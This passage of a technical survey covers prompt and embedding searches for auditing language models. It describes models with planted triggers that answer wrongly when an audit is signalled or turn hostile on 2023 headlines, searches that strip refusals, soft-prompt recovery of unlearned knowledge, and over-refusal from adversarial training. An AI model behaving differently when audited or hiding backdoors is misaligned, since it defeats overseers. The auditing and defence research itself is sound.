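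Nordby also tried to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. On web text, the chat version had a loss of 2.334 and the original version 2.310. With a trained soft prompt of 64 vectors for each version, the losses fell to 2.294 and 2.285, so the gap shrank by about two-thirds. Training one for the original version too was a sensible control, because some of the improvement came from adapting to a new data set. But the chat version still wrote dialogue far more often than the original, a difference that the average loss barely reflects.

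### Searching for a planted trigger

*ContextBench* includes ten models with known triggers, so it can measure how often a search misses a behaviour known to be present. It also has 205 internal features to activate and 500 short stories to edit. The researchers tested evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) and two variants: EPO-Assist, in which GPT-4o rewrites the candidates, and EPO-Inpainting, in which a second model rewrites only the less important tokens.

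A text counted as fluent if its average log loss per token was between 3 and 9. With natural logarithms, this corresponds to a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100, so the upper end allows very odd text. The table shows how often, within this range, each method activated a feature more strongly than three alternatives.

| Method | Beat standard EPO | Beat GPT-4o | Beat the best example from ordinary text |
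|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) | 6.3% | 82.1% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o had a written description of each feature and examples of text that activated it, but these could be misleading. For instance, the search showed that one feature responded mostly to the number "1", which its description did not make clear.

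In the story task, a method writes a new sentence in the middle of a story to change the word the model predicts at the end. In one story, a hiker checks the forecast, packs extra water and reaches the summit "triumphant". EPO changed the sentence so that he "chose unsuitable gear", which made "injured" more likely. GPT-4o did best on this task, but it was the only method given the target word. EPO sometimes exploited loopholes. For example, when the goal was for economists to call a healthcare plan "rash", it wrote about shingles and fever, which made the model more likely to predict the medical sense of the word.

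Finding the planted triggers was much harder. Some models gave wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained a password or a log indicating an audit. Another model wrote a hostile sentence when the prompt contained news headlines from 2023.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token or three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Log indicating an audit | 0% | 0% |
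| Headlines from 2023 (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The researchers checked about 50 outputs per method, so EPO's lead on the one-token password comes from only one or two outputs.

Longer passwords are hard to find because getting half of the phrase right brings no improvement, as with the German greeting in an earlier section.

The search can also produce the behaviour without finding the trigger. Some models dropped their refusals when given a password, and EPO sometimes made them do the same by changing the question or the task. The auditor then knows that the model can behave in the unwanted way, but not which input someone planted.

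The search worked much better with a better target. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the audit trigger from the model's activations, then used EPO to search for inputs that scored highly on the classifier. These inputs produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. However, training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have when looking for an unknown trigger.

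### Searching for what a feature responds to

An auditor may instead start with a feature inside the model and search for inputs that activate it. Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT for this and tested it on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each search took about 80 seconds on one graphics card. ADAPT found a stronger activation than GCG for 70.4% of the features, EPO for 78.6%, and BEAST, a beam search that doesn't use gradients, for 84.0%.

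ADAPT can also search for an input that activates two features at once. For one feature related to Marvel films and another related to magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Stark is the surname of a Marvel character). It found no such prompt for some other pairs because the features were incompatible.

GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the features in these tests, whereas EPO almost always won in *ContextBench*. The two comparisons measured different things. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when scoring the results and gave GCG six separate starting prompts. In *ContextBench*, most of GCG's prompts were too unnatural to count.

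The two studies also differ on whether fluency makes a prompt more informative. *ContextBench* predicts that fluent inputs will reveal more about why a behaviour occurs. Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them a co-author, rate how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. A fluency penalty did not make GCG's prompts clearer, and ADAPT's prompts were clearer than GCG's with or without the penalty. Prompts that produced stronger activations were generally clearer.

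Cardoso and colleagues argue that a feature is a more specific target than a behaviour. A model can stop refusing for several unrelated reasons, so a prompt that stops the refusals may reveal little about the reason that interests the auditor. A prompt that strongly activates a particular feature is more likely to contain what that feature detects.

### The best and worst answers for a reward model

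A reward model scores an answer to a request, and the score is meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to train chat models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for the answers that ten open reward models score highest and lowest.

Researchers used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This takes 128,000 or 256,000 evaluations, depending on the model, and covers every possible one-token answer. The search also can't introduce new behaviour into the reward model, because it changes only the answer, and the answer's score is what the researchers want to know.

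Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "sonder", a rare word for realising that strangers have lives as rich as one's own. It gave its lowest scores mainly to violent words and insults. The other ranked "freedom" above "love" and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

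Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the visitors did so for about 65%. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320th. "Black people" ranked around 203rd among visitors and 6,591st among the models.

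The website's visitors are not a representative sample, so a disagreement with them isn't necessarily an error. But the low scores for minority groups fit a pattern, as the name of one religious group appeared in the lowest-scoring answers that Christian and colleagues found for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. They suspect that reward models learn to penalise such words because the words often appear in rejected answers in the training data, but they did not test this explanation.

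Common words also tended to score higher. After accounting for how positive or negative each word is, this effect was clear in two models for the "best" thing, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". It may come from the language models that the reward models were built on, which had learned to predict common words.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a version of GCG. On one model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, while "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, the code for bold type, scored 9.05. The increase is about a third of the gap between that model's highest and lowest scores for single tokens. A chat model trained on such scores might learn to overuse bold type, but they did not train one to check.

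### Knowledge that a model was meant to forget

Soft prompts can also test whether knowledge remains after someone has changed a model's weights to remove it. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tried this on a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model correctly answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%.

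The researchers trained vectors that made the unlearned model begin its reply confidently, without including the answer in the training target. In the best setting, the model answered 30.9% of the questions correctly. Vectors shared across questions worked better than separate ones for each question, and one or five vectors worked better than 20. When the researchers trained shared vectors on a quarter of the questions, the model answered up to 28.6% of the rest.

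These figures are not directly comparable with the original model's 34.5%, which comes from a single attempt per question. Here, a question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any of several attempts, including text decoded from the model's middle layers. The best result using only the final layer was 25.5%. Asking the unlearned model each question 100 times, with sampling made more random and no trained vectors, gave 27.8%. Much of the recovery may therefore come from repeated attempts. Combining the vectors with repeated sampling gave 38.2%, which is higher than the original model's score.

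A second test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on these facts and then applied two unlearning methods. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.26 to 0.28 with ordinary questions and 0.49 to 0.54 with trained vectors. But they did not run the same test on a model that had never seen the facts, and a confident opening could make any model write something that resembles an answer and shares words with the correct one. They acknowledge that they did not check whether their vectors made the model invent more facts.

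### Teaching instead of revealing

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison for a stronger kind of search. They trained vectors to make a model produce the exact answers from TOFU, and doubled the number of vectors whenever a search failed. If unlearning had worked, the unlearned models should have needed more vectors than the models that still knew the facts. The table shows the average number of vectors needed.

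| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on them, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Models that had never seen the invented authors produced the answers about as easily as models trained on them, so the number of vectors needed does not indicate what a model knew. That number also depended on the length of the search. With up to 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

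The vectors can work this way because they are large enough to store the answers. Chen and colleagues showed this with random character strings, which no model could have learned in training. A single vector made the model write a given string of 150 characters, and ten vectors were enough for more than 400. With 94 possible characters, a string of 150 contains about 980 bits of information, a small fraction of the 65,536 bits that one vector can hold.

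A soft prompt therefore reveals knowledge only if the model had that knowledge before the search. If the training target contains the answer, the search can put the answer into the vectors, and the model then repeats it. Chen and colleagues criticise embedding attacks in general, but their criticism applies less directly to the Harry Potter test, where the training targets did not contain the answers and the vectors also worked on new questions. The correct answers must have come from the model's knowledge or from lucky guesses over many attempts. Running the same test on a model that had never seen the books would show how many were guesses.

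Chen and colleagues also tried to tell the cases apart by training a classifier to distinguish vectors found on the original models from those found on the models trained on TOFU. The classifier fitted its training data but did not work on vectors from the unlearned models.

### What makes a search good evidence?

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence when a search succeeds:

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{absent})}$$

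Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the search succeeds on 90% of models with the behaviour and 5% of models without it, a success raises the probability to 67%. If the search succeeds on every model, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the probability stays at 10%.

The same reasoning applies to failed searches. Neither method in *ContextBench* ever found the two-token password, so failing to find such a password is hardly evidence that there isn't one. If a search has a 5% chance of finding a one-token password when one exists, a single failure lowers a 10% probability that there is one to only 9.5%. Sixty independent failures would lower it to about 0.5%.

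To estimate how often the search succeeds by teaching the model a behaviour, an auditor can run it on a model known to lack that behaviour. Such a model is easy to find for invented facts but not for common knowledge, where the auditor may have to train a new model without the relevant data. To estimate how often the search finds a behaviour that is already there, the auditor can plant a similar one in a copy of the model and search for it. The planted behaviour should be as hard to find as the suspected one, since finding a one-token password is weak evidence that the search can find longer ones.

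Testing the vectors on new tasks helps to show whether they exposed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. If vectors trained on some questions also work on others, they can't simply contain the answers. They could still have taught a general skill, but the experiments by Petrov and colleagues suggest that a prefix mostly selects or combines skills the model already has. If a single fact has no related question to hold out for testing, the training target should leave out the answer, as in the Harry Potter test.

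Keeping a prompt short tightly limits the information it can hold if it consists of tokens, but not if it consists of vectors. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can specify at most 45 bits, enough to encode the answers to about 22 four-option questions. If a three-token prompt makes a model answer hundreds of such questions correctly, most of the knowledge must come from the model. A single vector can store far more than 45 bits. Chen and colleagues suggest that token searches may suit audits better for this reason, although it is unclear whether these searches are strong enough to recover a specific forgotten passage.

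Fluent inputs are easier to check, because an auditor can see whether the prompt contains the answer or tells the model to misbehave. They are also more likely to occur in ordinary use. But requiring fluency narrows the search, so it may miss triggers made of unusual text.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Once a search has found inputs that cause an unwanted behaviour, developers can train the model to behave well on them. This is called adversarial training. Doing it with token searches is expensive, because the model changes during training and each update needs fresh inputs. Searching over embeddings is much cheaper. One training step works like this:

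1. Take a request that the model should refuse and look up its embeddings.
2. Keep the weights fixed and change the embeddings over a few gradient steps, so that a harmful answer becomes more likely.
3. Keep the changed embeddings fixed and update the weights, so that the model refuses anyway.
4. Update the weights on ordinary requests as well, so that the model stays useful.

If $\delta$ is the change to the embeddings and $\Delta$ the set of allowed changes, the goal is

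$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{refuse}}\big(\theta,\, E(x) + \delta\big)\Big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, which are no longer frozen, and $\lambda$ is the importance of ordinary usefulness.

The 500-round GCG search described earlier takes about as much computation as 257,500 forward passes. Ten gradient steps on the embeddings take as much as 30 forward passes, or about 8,600 times less. Schwinn and colleagues likewise say embedding searches are about four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token searches.

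Xhonneux and colleagues developed this kind of training in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). They reported that it made five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters substantially more robust to attacks that search for tokens, although training used only attacks on embeddings. This can work because replacing a token also changes an embedding. But the replacement may fall outside the set of changes allowed in training, and a freely optimised soft prompt can almost certainly fall outside it too.

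Over-refusal is the main risk, because a model that refuses everything has a very low refusal loss. The usefulness term counteracts this only if its examples include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a computer process. A test of general knowledge contains few such requests, so a model can keep its score and still refuse too much. Over-refusal can be as severe as in the experiments of Dherin and colleagues, where some optimised inputs made the model refuse most harmless requests.

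The training may also fail to remove the behaviour. If the search produces the behaviour without finding the planted trigger, as happened in *ContextBench*, training on the inputs it found may leave the trigger working. Repeating the same search afterwards is a poor check, because the model has been trained on the kind of inputs that search finds. A different search is a better test, and so is a small amount of further training. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on unrelated data brought back knowledge or behaviour that developers thought they had removed.
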